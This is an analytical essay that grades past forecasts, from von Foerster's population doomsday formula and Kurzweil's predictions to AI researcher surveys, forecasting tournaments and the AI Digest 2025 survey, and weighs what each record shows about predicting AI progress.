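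He was right about the population level, but the growth rate had already started to fall. From 1960 to 1974 world population grew by about 2.1% a year, faster than the 1.7% in the formula. Over the next 13 years the actual rate fell to 1.7%, while the formula's rose to 2.2%. Because the population was already above the formula's figure, it stayed above it until about 1993.

Writers disagree about when population departed from the formula, probably because it first grew faster than the formula predicted, then slower, and only later fell below the predicted total. Golosovsky (2009), in *Models of the World human population growth*, dates the departure from 1960, *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) from the late 1970s, and IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) from around 1993. Someone who checked only the total in 1987 would have found the forecast still accurate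 at least several years after its mechanism had failed.

The mechanism failed because people chose to have fewer children, which the formula didn't allow for. The world's population growth rate peaked in the 1960s, and the birth rate is now slightly under half its 1960 level. Von Foerster's team did make their forecast conditional, writing in the paper's subtitle that population would approach infinity if it kept growing as it had for two millennia. They also recommended cutting the birth rate to about half, which is roughly what happened, though without the central control they had in mind.

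Their confidence in the curve is harder to defend. They calculated that Charlemagne could have used it to predict doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30, and took the shrinking error as a reason to trust it. But the error only measured how well the curve fitted the past, and even that fit may have been partly luck. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025) finds that this kind of growth, with a singularity in 2030, describes the years from 1700 to 2000 but not all of human history.

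Some AI forecasts rest on the same feedback, in which growth speeds up further growth. Von Foerster's case suggests watching the growth rate as well as the level, because the population growth rate fell behind his forecast more than a decade before the forecast looked wrong. His case doesn't refute the AI forecasts, since population growth slowed as people chose to have smaller families, a choice AI systems don't make.

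### Has AI always been twenty years away?

A short list of famous predictions is a poor sample, because people remember the most embarrassing ones. *How We’re Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) drew on 257 predictions about AI made since the 1950s. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, a group concerned with the risks of advanced AI, had collected them from the literature. Armstrong and Sotala judged that 95 of them gave a timeline for AI with roughly human abilities, and assigned each of those a single median date.

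They then tested two popular beliefs about AI predictions. One is that people always predict AI will arrive in 15 to 25 years. The data supported this, as both experts and non-experts named dates in that range more often than any other. The other, sometimes called the Maes-Garreau law, is that people predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths, in time to benefit from it. The data didn't support this, and they also found that experts' predictions contradicted each other widely and looked no different from those of non-experts, or from past predictions that had already failed.

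AI Impacts later reviewed this work and trusts less of it. It doubts the comparison of experts with non-experts because of errors in the analysis. Even if the two groups do give similar dates, non-experts may have got theirs from experts. AI Impacts agrees that the lifetime effect is probably not substantial. It sees weak evidence for a cluster at around 20 years, and little evidence that a bias causes it.

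An unbiased forecaster could say "20 years" for decades. Suppose AI has the same chance of arriving every year, about 3.4%. The median wait is then 20 years, and if AI hasn't arrived after ten years, the median wait is still 20 years, so repeating the number wouldn't be a mistake. Assuming a constant chance is crude, since researchers learn things in ten years. AI Impacts takes the similarity of old and newer predictions as weak evidence that forecasters weren't responding much to what had been learned.

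The 95 predictions also came from a narrow range of sources. Muehlhauser classified 65 forecasts from a later version of the collection. Five came from the first AI scientists, 18 from a close-knit group of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 from interviews that one person, Alexander Kruel, conducted in 2011 and 2012. One of those 1990s futurists co-founded the organisation that had the predictions collected. A search by people with other contacts might have found quite different forecasts.

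The Kruel interviews also matter because someone who said "15 to 25 years" in 2012 meant 2027–2037 and can't have been proved wrong yet. Armstrong and Sotala showed that such predictions resembled earlier failed ones, which is a reason to doubt them but not a measure of their accuracy. If something like human-level AI arrives around 2030, a good part of the predictions in their dataset will have been about right, and the experts' record may look better.

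### Kurzweil's scores, from 94% to 7%

Ray Kurzweil's predictions for 2029 and 2045 are still open, but people have graded hundreds of his others. Most of these assessments use *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), in which he described life in 2009, 2019 and later decades.

Kurzweil first graded his predictions himself. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010) describes a note in which he counted 108 predictions for 2009 and called 89 entirely correct and another 13 "essentially correct", by which he meant that they would come true within a few years. He later counted 127 successes among 147 predictions, the source of the 86% success rate that his admirers repeat.

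Stuart Armstrong thought these scores needed an outside check. For *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), he split Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements, and nine volunteers rated them on a five-point scale from true to false. A second group, recruited through the website Youtopia, rated them more harshly. In 2020 he repeated the exercise with the predictions for 2019, using 105 statements and 34 assessors, who returned 3,078 ratings. The software engineer Dan Luu graded a different set, Wikipedia's list of Kurzweil's predictions, which a well-known article had cited to support the 86% figure.

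| Grader | Predictions | True or mostly true | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, 2010 | 108 for 2009 | 94% | – |
| Kurzweil, later count | 147 for 2009 | 86% | – |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's 34 assessors | 105 for 2019 | 24% | 65% |
| Luu | Wikipedia's list | 7% | – |

Kurzweil's leniency about dates explains only a small part of the gap. If we remove the "essentially correct" predictions, his scores drop to 82% and 78%, still about twice what Armstrong's volunteers gave him. Most of the remaining gap comes from how he interpreted the wording of his predictions.

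Kurzweil had written, for instance, that three-dimensional chips would be common by 2009. In 2010 he maintained that many if not most new semiconductors were 3-D chips, but a market survey projected that they would reach only about 6% of the market outside memory by 2015. He had also predicted displays built into eyeglasses, and counted this as correct because some existed and he had never said they would be common. He had said that people would commonly use translation software on the phone, and in support he pointed to apps released at the very end of 2009. A reader in 1999 would surely have taken all three predictions to claim more than this.

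The score also depends on how the text is split into predictions. Kurzweil wrote that by 2009 intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong counted this as two predictions, and a volunteer marked the first false and the second true. Kurzweil therefore got half marks for a mistaken forecast about intelligent roads, because local roads were still conventional. Splitting can also lower his score. If three statements depend on a fourth that turns out false, a grader who treats them as one prediction will count one miss, while a grader who separates them will count four.

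The volunteers aren't a perfect standard either. Two groups rated Kurzweil's 2009 predictions, and their results differed by 12 percentage points. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* suggested that some volunteers may not have known about technologies that already existed. Armstrong told the assessors of the 2019 predictions to ignore how trivial a statement was, so "people will breathe oxygen" would have counted as a success.

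Luu's 7% isn't comparable with the other figures, because both the list and the grader were different, but it undermines the claim that the Wikipedia list supports an accuracy of 86%. For the 1999 book, accuracy seems to have been between 30% and 42% for predictions ten years ahead, and about 24% for those twenty years ahead. Accuracy appears to fall as predictions look further ahead, but different people graded the two sets, and the difference between 30% and 24% is smaller than the difference between the results from the two groups who graded the predictions for 2009.

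Nobody knows whether these scores are good, because nobody collected other people's predictions from 1999 for comparison. Armstrong suspects most people would have done much worse. He calls Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster who is very poor at assessing himself. One reader's margin notes would have been a better baseline than anything the graders had. He remembered marking which predictions he agreed with when he read the book as a high-school student, and he offered to look for his copy.

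### What he got wrong

Kurzweil's worst predictions were about physical things. The 34 assessors agreed perfectly on only five of the 2019 statements, and they rated all five false. Armstrong noted that the virtual reality predictions particularly lowered Kurzweil's score. The carbon nanotube chips he predicted never became standard. In 2005 Kurzweil told an audience that "by 2010 computers will disappear" into clothing and the environment, with images written directly onto the retina.

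He did badly on biology too. In 2001 he wrote that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to human life expectancy every year. According to Luu, Kurzweil said that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year per year, when it was rising by about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and then assumed that the rise would accelerate. A plot of the data since 1950 would have shown a roughly steady rise that was, if anything, slowing. By 2016 he had pushed the date back 18 years, to 2029.

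Luu thinks the same habit spoiled many of the other predictions. Kurzweil expected exponential or faster growth almost everywhere, and overstated the evidence to fit. When he claimed that computing was growing faster than exponentially, chip engineers already expected gains in processor speed to slow, and undergraduate courses were teaching this. Like von Foerster's team, he looked at the shape of the curve and ignored what was producing it.

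His predictions about software have proved more accurate. He predicted that 2019 would see wide use of neural networks, speech recognition and everyday machine translation, though a commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* pointed out that several of these predictions had come true only in the last few years before the deadline. Kurzweil had also predicted in the 1980s that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998. It happened in 1997, so he was off by one year, a far smaller error than Simon's 30.

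Some of Kurzweil's successes needed little foresight. His admirers praise him for predicting in 1990 that portable computers would give people access to libraries and information services through international networks, but IEEE Spectrum notes that the French were already using almost three million terminals for such purposes in 1987. Still, only about two million people worldwide had internet access in 1990, and 124 million had it ten years later, so he was right about something that many people at the time would have doubted.

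Other predictions correctly anticipated what technology could do but not how people would use it. Kurzweil said most meetings and most teaching would take place remotely by 2019. The technology made this possible, but people preferred to meet in person, and many moved online only when the pandemic forced them to in early 2020.

Some of Kurzweil's readers have suggested that he is simply early, and that his predictions for 2009 came true in 2019. Most of his 2019 predictions should be true by 2029 if everything runs ten years late, or by 2039 if everything takes twice as long as he thinks. Armstrong has proposed grading them again in both years. A single delay for everything seems unlikely, because his software predictions did much better than those about chips and longevity.

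### Are other futurists any better?

Luu found that other futurists did about as badly as Kurzweil. He used Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists to avoid picking his own targets, and everyone on it whose predictions he could check had a poor record. He scored the physicist Michio Kaku at 3% and the business futurist Patrick Dixon, the best of them, at 10%. The predictions of Alvin Toffler, who wrote *Future Shock*, were mostly too vague to score, but Toffler tended to declare a trend important just as it was about to stop. In Luu's view, these futurists each applied one or two big ideas to every subject, knew little about most of those subjects, and never seriously reviewed their past mistakes.

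Luu contrasts them with people who knew their own field deeply. He gives the programmer Steve Yegge 50%, and credits Microsoft's early leadership with an uncannily accurate picture of which technologies would matter, though their timing was too vague to grade. This half of the comparison is much weaker because, as Luu admits, he chose the accurate forecasters from memory, and people remember forecasters who were right. His top score, 100% for the economist Bryan Caplan, comes mostly from very conservative bets against other people's rash ones. Those bets show good judgement about betting, but they wouldn't have told anyone what was coming.

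Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, reached a more positive verdict in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems … Fine* (2022). He had commissioned the consultancy Arb Research to collect and grade several hundred predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, many of them about events decades away. Asimov and Clarke got nearly half of their gradable predictions right, and Heinlein about a third. Karnofsky concluded that long-range prediction is hard but not hopeless, and that people who put more effort into it and state probabilities might do better than these writers.

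The two verdicts differ more than the evidence behind them does. Asimov's and Clarke's scores are close to the 42% that Armstrong's volunteers gave Kurzweil, and whether that is fine or poor depends on how hard the predictions were. Luu's single-digit scores are much lower, but he graded other people's predictions and did so strictly. No one has yet had the same graders score Kurzweil, Kaku and Clarke under the same rules.

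I would give Luu's criticism of method more weight than his percentages, because the criticism applies to forecasts that haven't come due. Forecasters who extended trends in population, life expectancy and processor speed without asking what drove them were wrong, even though each trend had held for years. Karnofsky's evidence doesn't contradict this, but it is a reason not to dismiss every forecast more than ten years ahead. Nearly half of the specific long-range claims in that record were right, which is far more than guesswork would produce.

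## How well have surveys of AI researchers predicted progress?

A survey is a fairer sample of forecasts than a list of famous predictions, because a large group answers the same questions and all the answers are reported. AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times, and the forecast dates for most of the smaller events in its 2016 survey have now passed.

### How the surveys work

AI Impacts invites everyone it can reach who has recently published at certain leading AI venues. It used two conferences in 2016 and 2022, and has used five conferences and a journal since then. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" to avoid especially attracting people with strong views on AI risk. AI Impacts also pays respondents. About 15% of those it contacted took part in 2023, and 10% did in the latest survey, which ran in December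 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, says AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, got 2,052 replies and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

A low response rate distorts the result only if the people who reply think differently from those who don't. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia replied at 84% of the average rate in 2023, and they expected HLMI earlier than others did. The survey's authors also think it underrepresents staff at the leading AI companies, who publish less than they used to. The first gap makes the survey's dates slightly later than the field as a whole would give, and the second probably does too.

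The timing questions come in two forms, and AI Impacts randomly assigns each respondent to one of them for the whole survey. In the *fixed-probabilities* form, respondents estimate how many years it will take for an event to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened. In the *fixed-years* form, they estimate the probability that it happens within, say, 10, 20 and 50 years. Both forms produce three points on a probability curve for each respondent.

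*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) describes two more steps needed to turn thousands of such answers into one date. The analyst fits a smooth probability curve to each person's three points and then combines the curves. Both steps involve judgement. Suppose three people put the chance of HLMI by 2040 at 95%, 30% and 25%. The average is 50%, so an analyst who averages the curves will report a median date of 2040. An analyst who takes the middle answer for each year gets 30% for 2040 and will report a later date.

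The HLMI medians in the table come from Portfolio, and the respondent counts come from AI Impacts' page of latest results, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The 2016 figure for full automation is the median answer of 100 years in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), and the 2022 and 2023 figures come from Grace and colleagues.

| Survey | Respondents | HLMI, 50% chance | Wait for HLMI | Full automation of labour, 50% chance |
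|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 years | 2116 |
| Summer 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 37 years | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 years | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 years | 2098 |

The forecast date for HLMI barely changed for six years, then moved 17 years earlier in about two and a half years. The largest shift was between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included the release of ChatGPT. AI Impacts also widened its pool of researchers between those two surveys, so some of the shift could come from asking different people. The wording of the questions stayed almost the same throughout. The series leaves out a 2019 survey by other researchers because it reworded many of the questions, according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022).

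AI Impacts didn't publish the December 2024 results until September 2026, so the 2042 estimate reflects what AI researchers expected two years ago.

### How much the wording changes the answer

The gap between HLMI and full automation of labour has appeared in all of these surveys. In December 2024, respondents expected HLMI in 18 years and full automation in 74. AI Impacts assigns the questions at random, so the gap must come mostly from the questions rather than the respondents. According to Portfolio, the survey team has no clear explanation, but they think the definitions and phrasing contribute.

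The form of the question affects forecasts even when the event is the same. In 2016, respondents asked how many years it would take for HLMI to have a 50% chance gave a median answer of 40 years, but those asked for the probability of HLMI within 40 years gave a median of 30%. (The 40-year answer is presumably why some writers give 2056 as the 2016 median, although the combined curve gives 2061.) The same thing happened with a much smaller event, AI being able to write a top-forty song. Respondents asked for a date gave it an even chance in ten years, but those asked for a probability put the chance within ten years at 27.5%.

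AI Impacts reported that people consistently give later forecasts when they have to state a probability. Patrick Levermore, a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, looked at ten of the tasks and found later forecasts for five, no difference for three, and earlier forecasts for two.

These effects matter less for tracking opinion over time. The HLMI question may measure researchers' beliefs poorly, but it has been nearly the same in all four surveys, and the predicted dates have clearly moved earlier.

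### Scoring the 2016 milestones

The 2016 survey also asked about 32 narrow tasks, such as folding laundry, transcribing speech and winning at games. In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, Levermore (2023) checked the forecasts as of February 2023, six and a half years after the survey.

Survey respondents had forecast when each task would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could do it in under a year if it chose to. Outsiders can't observe that, so Levermore checked whether any AI system had publicly done each task by February 2023. He compared the results with the forecasts for five and a half years after the survey, which left a year for a lab to build the system.

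By that point, the median forecast dates for eight tasks had passed. Levermore judged that AI had managed four of them: grouping objects it had never seen before, sorting very large lists, answering factual questions better than experts, and winning at the World Series of Poker. It hadn't beaten people at StarCraft or Angry Birds, mastered Atari games after 20 minutes of training, or folded laundry as well as a person. Based on the stated probabilities, AI should have managed about five of the eight.

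AI managed another six tasks before their median forecast dates, which were all ten years after the survey. These were writing good Python code, transcribing speech as well as humans, making a video from a photograph, explaining how it plays a game, and answering two kinds of open question. That brought the total to ten tasks, and Levermore estimated that the forecasts had implied about nine.

For the Brier score, he rounded each forecast down to the nearest probability that the respondents had actually stated, or up to 10% if it was lower than that. This put 24 tasks at 10%, seven at 50% and one at 90%. Six of the 24 had happened, and so had the one at 90%:

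$$\frac{6(0.1-1)^2 + 18(0.1-0)^2 + 7(0.5)^2 + (0.9-1)^2}{32} = \frac{6.80}{32} \approx 0.21$$

Levermore's first version gave 0.19. He later corrected it to 0.21, which matches this calculation. He worried that the rounding was unfair to the experts, but it makes little difference, since drawing straight lines between their stated points gives 0.22.

Levermore considers a score of 0.21 fairly good. The experts would have scored worse if they had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long (0.27) or to happen 1.5 times sooner (0.29), so they were about right on the overall pace. He also shuffled the forecasts among the tasks at random, got a score of 0.31, and took this as slight evidence that the experts knew which areas of AI would advance fastest.

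That last conclusion looks too generous. Shuffling puts confident forecasts on the wrong tasks, which makes it an easy baseline to beat. A better baseline gives every task the average of the experts' forecasts, about 29%. That would have scored 0.215, compared with the experts' 0.213, so their knowledge of particular tasks added almost nothing to their knowledge of the overall pace. Levermore had the impression that progress had been faster than the experts expected in text and code, and slower in games and robotics.

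How accurate the experts appear also depends on who judges which tasks have been achieved. Levermore says his judgements were somewhat subjective, and gives a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 15 tasks achieved. The experts would have been a little too optimistic if the number was seven, and would have greatly underestimated the pace of progress if it was 15. He counted only what companies had made public, so the true number of feasible tasks was probably higher than ten. He also warns that accuracy over six years may be weak evidence of accuracy over forty.

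A new scoring could cover far more of the forecasts, because by the summer of 2026, ten years after the survey, the median dates for 28 of the 32 tasks had passed. The other four tasks were deciphering a language unknown to humanity (2036), writing a New York Times bestseller (2046), winning the Putnam mathematics competition for undergraduates (2051), and producing and proving top-level theorems (2066). The last two are in mathematics, where the researchers' dates now look least accurate.

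### The unsolved problem expected around 2054

In the December 2024 survey, researchers estimated when AI would solve an unsolved mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each of these seven problems in 2000. Todd gives the researchers' median estimate as about 2054.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had solved one of the seven problems, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. As of late October, nobody had formally validated the result, and Todd thinks validation could take several years. Until the result is validated, it can't be used to score the forecast.

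If the proof holds, the event came 21 months after the survey and about 28 years before the median forecast of 2054. If the researchers thought it equally likely to happen in every year, that median implies a chance of about 4% by September 2026. The forecast would be a bad miss, even allowing for the bias from looking at milestones that arrive early.

If the December 2024 survey kept the 2016 definition of "feasible," the miss is larger, because a task that a lab completes in September 2026 could have been feasible as early as September 2025, about nine months after the survey. There is also evidence beyond this one proof that researchers underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. By October 2026, OpenAI was claiming to have solved hundreds of other long-standing problems. The survey question gave the Millennium Prize Problems only as an example, so a solution to another famous problem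 might count too. But a grader would have to decide which problems are hard enough, and mathematicians would have to check those proofs as well.

Other experts were less sceptical than the median respondent. Sarma and colleagues report a 2025 survey that asked the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave it an 81% chance, and another quarter gave it 30%. The median of 2054 in AI Impacts' survey also implies a chance of about 30% by 2040, if the chance is the same every year. The typical researcher in that survey was therefore about as sceptical as the most sceptical part of the panel. The panel had the advantage of answering later, in a year when AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

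Researchers seem to have predicted progress on practical software tasks more accurately. Grace and colleagues report that respondents to the 2023 survey gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI would be able to build a payment-processing website and to *fine-tune* a language model (adapt an existing model by training it further). Coding systems in late 2026 can probably do both. If so, the forecasts were roughly right or slightly late, and were off by far less than 28 years.

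### Poor forecasters or strict readers?

Most AI researchers have no training in forecasting, so lack of skill is an obvious explanation for their late dates. The wording effects support this explanation, since someone with a settled view of when HLMI will arrive shouldn't give a later date because the question asks for a probability instead of a year. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, adds that the 2023 respondents gave only a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans two years after HLMI. He finds this absurd, since machines would by definition already be better at everything. The answers don't strictly contradict each other, because machines could be slightly better at every task without being vastly better, but they don't suggest much careful thought. AI Impacts itself sees little reason to think that the forecasts are highly reliable.

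However, superforecasters predicted recent progress less accurately than AI experts did, which suggests that lack of forecasting skill was not the main cause. Lack of skill also makes the 2016 results hard to explain, because those respondents were no better trained and got the overall pace about right.

Perhaps the researchers were better forecasters than they look and had a more demanding standard in mind than the people who grade them. "Transcribe speech as well as humans" could mean in a quiet room or in a noisy bar with three people talking at once. A researcher who imagines the noisy bar will give a later date, and that date will look too late to a grader who accepts the quiet room. This ambiguity probably affects the vaguer milestones.

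Strict reading of the questions can't explain errors on questions with only one reading. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems, the median expert surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute predicted a top score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that a system reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The experts were forecasting a number, which left little room for a strict reading, but the median forecast was still about five years too late. The Navier–Stokes problem also leaves little room for interpretation, since a proof is either correct or it isn't.

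A simpler explanation, which fits more of the evidence, is that progress sped up and almost nobody was sure it would stay fast. Todd says that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster pace that began in 2024 would last. He often put his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one, and they were too slow. The researchers who answered in December 2024 had even less evidence. This would also explain why the 2016 forecasts held up until early 2023 and why skilled forecasters later made the same mistake as everyone else.

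Reading the definition strictly will matter most for HLMI, which requires machines to do *every* task better and more cheaply than people. If AI can do nearly all tasks by 2032 but can't do the last few until 2042, many people will say the researchers' forecast was ten years too late, even though their median date was exactly right for the question they answered.

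## How well have forecasting tournaments and expert panels predicted progress?

Most tournament forecasts of AI's test scores have been too low, and forecasts of some other kinds of progress have been too high. These errors occurred even though tournaments often pay for accuracy and should be less affected by untrained respondents and vague questions than AI Impacts' surveys are.

### Two benchmarks, 2021–2023

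In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher at Berkeley, and his research group started a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays its forecasters for accuracy. Forecasters predicted the best score that any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June in each of the next four years. The two best-known benchmarks were MATH, a set of problems from mathematics competitions, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions from high-school to postgraduate level.

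In *AI forecasting one year in*, Steinhardt (2022) compared the first forecasts with the results. The best MATH score was 6.9% when the contest began. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, but the result was 50.3%, close to what they had expected for 2025. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and the result was about 68%. Both results were in the far tails of the forecasters' distributions. They also slightly underestimated progress on video but overestimated progress on robustness, which here meant correctly classifying images altered to fool the system.

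The MATH forecasters had some bad luck, because the 50.3% score came out on the day of the deadline and they would have looked much better if it had come a day later. Hypermind's software also limited how much uncertainty forecasters could express on some questions. But Steinhardt had separately paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record and an interest in AI, whose members could enter any distribution. They gave only about a 25% chance of a score above 50.3% by 2026, and AI reached that level four years earlier.

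Steinhardt suspected that most AI researchers would have done even worse. When his group released MATH, at least one person told them the dataset was pointless because its problems were far beyond what AI could do.

Steinhardt entered his own forecasts for the second year, and *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt 2023) reports that they held up well. The best MATH score in June 2023 was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and the MMLU result was at the 66th. The Metaculus community did about as well. Hypermind's forecasters had an extra month, but the MMLU result again fell far outside their range. Their median forecast was 72.5%, although Steinhardt had pointed out at the time that combining two existing systems would already give about 74%.

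Two results near the middle of a distribution are weak evidence of skill, and Steinhardt found gaps in his own reasoning, such as forgetting that companies usually train larger models on more data. He ranked Metaculus and himself first, then the AI experts and superforecasters from a larger 2022 tournament, and Hypermind last. The tournament's participants hadn't made forecasts for 2023, so he could only compare their 2024 forecasts with newer ones from Metaculus. Later results showed that the superforecasters' forecasts had been too low, as he had judged.

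### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the larger tournament from June to October 2022. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were mostly experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains that the two groups were supposed to argue in teams, with prizes for accuracy, until they converged on good predictions, but they didn't converge on most of the risks.

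By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to what AI later achieved.

| AI result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
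| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The three benchmark figures are presumably the probabilities that each group gave to a score at least that high. If so, a forecaster whose median was exactly right would have given 50%, and the experts' forecasts were also too low, though not by much on QuALITY. The experts gave each of the four results two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. But all four results depended on better language models, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones.

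The Olympiad question makes both groups look slightly worse than they were, because it could resolve by 2025 only if AI won early. The three benchmark questions avoid this bias because they had a fixed date. On those, the superforecasters averaged 12.2% and the experts 30.0%, so both groups' forecasts were still too low.

Both groups made the opposite mistake about climate technology, expecting faster progress than occurred. Hydrogen from renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year, far less than the 320,000 tonnes the superforecasters had expected and the 600,000 the experts had.

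In both fields, the experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. The AI experts may have understood their field better, but it's also possible that people who work on a technology tend to expect more from it, and that this happened to help in AI.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public did much worse, scoring at roughly the tournament's 3rd percentile.

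Individual participants still failed to beat two simple baselines, "no change" and "the trend continues". These baselines were hard to beat because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, though "no change" would have done very badly on the AI benchmarks. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. Weak evidence suggests the median beat "no change", but it didn't beat "the trend continues".

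The organisers had also hoped to learn whose views on long-run risks deserve more trust. The AI experts put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the superforecasters put it at 0.38%. Short-run accuracy gave no reason to prefer either figure, because the people with the best short-run scores didn't cluster around one of them, and the correlations between short-run accuracy and the various risk estimates were all close to zero. Skill at short-run forecasting may be unrelated to skill at judging long-run risks. It's also possible that 38 questions, only some of them about AI, are too few to separate skill from luck, which would hide any relationship.

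The next group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on advanced AI, will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

### Metaculus' record by type of question

In 2019, Coefficient Giving commissioned a Metaculus tournament on AI progress. By June 2023, 69 of its 111 questions had clear answers. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, found no overall bias towards fast or slow progress, because errors in different directions cancelled out. The Metaculus community underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated computing power and the number of research papers. It also slightly overestimated economic measures, such as technology companies' share of the stock market, though that could be chance.

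The overestimates are weaker evidence about AI than they seem, because some of the computing questions were about the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. The number of papers that appear in six months can also depend on when conference deadlines fall.

The community's accuracy was mediocre, even with prize money. Its average logarithmic score was 0.70 in this tournament, compared with 2.17 on all of Metaculus' numerical questions. Higher scores are better, and treating every value as equally likely scores zero. Prieto also summarises Metaculus' own analysis of all 152 AI questions that had resolved by early 2023. Metaculus found that its forecasts were significantly better than chance but worse than its average on other subjects.

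Metaculus forecasts made about two years ahead were no less accurate than those made less than a year ahead, and questions with more forecasters didn't get better answers. Most of the questions came due before or soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, so these results don't measure how accurate Metaculus has been since AI became a much larger industry.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, asked its readers and followers to predict what would happen in AI by the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, analysed the answers with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. The 421 respondents were an unusual group. About three-quarters had some experience in AI, mostly five years or less, and half expected HLMI by 2030. Three-quarters also thought there was more than a 10% chance that HLMI would lead to something extremely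 bad, such as human extinction.

Some respondents also gave a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. The last column of the table shows how many of these ranges contained it. The starting scores include those of o3, an OpenAI model that came out while the survey was open.

| Question | Start | Median forecast | Result | Ranges containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; 1 is an expert's level) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
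| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

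Across the five benchmarks, an average of 81% of the ranges contained the result, almost exactly as many as should have. However, fewer than 40% of those who answered each question gave a range, and those who did may have been more careful than the rest.

The combined median forecast of 40% for FrontierMath was almost perfect, partly because two errors offset each other. People who answered before o3 came out had a median about 30% below the eventual result, while the median for those who answered afterwards was about 10% too high. The benchmark results are also less exact than they look, because OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025 and the RE-Bench result comes from one model on five of the seven tasks.

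Cybench was the benchmark that forecasters most clearly got wrong. Some respondents thought companies would avoid publishing high cybersecurity scores because these would attract scrutiny. Others argued that the tasks were hard, and so didn't expect the existing trend to continue.

The largest miss was revenue, which was almost twice the median forecast, even though few groups were more optimistic about AI than these respondents. Part of the error came from the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used an OpenAI number from August 2024. The real figure at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting point, so the outdated number explains roughly 40% of the error. The rest came from respondents underestimating growth, which was 4.8-fold.

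Respondents made the opposite mistake about public concern, expecting it to grow more than fourfold when it rose only slightly. Some of those with the highest forecasts had expected job losses and worries about safety to make AI a leading public issue within the year.

The survey also covered the ratings that OpenAI gives its own models for dangerous capabilities. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise, 65% for autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Many respondents doubted that AI could give non-experts meaningful help with such weapons. All three ratings rose, which gives the median forecasts a Brier score of 0.26, about the same as answering 50% every time.

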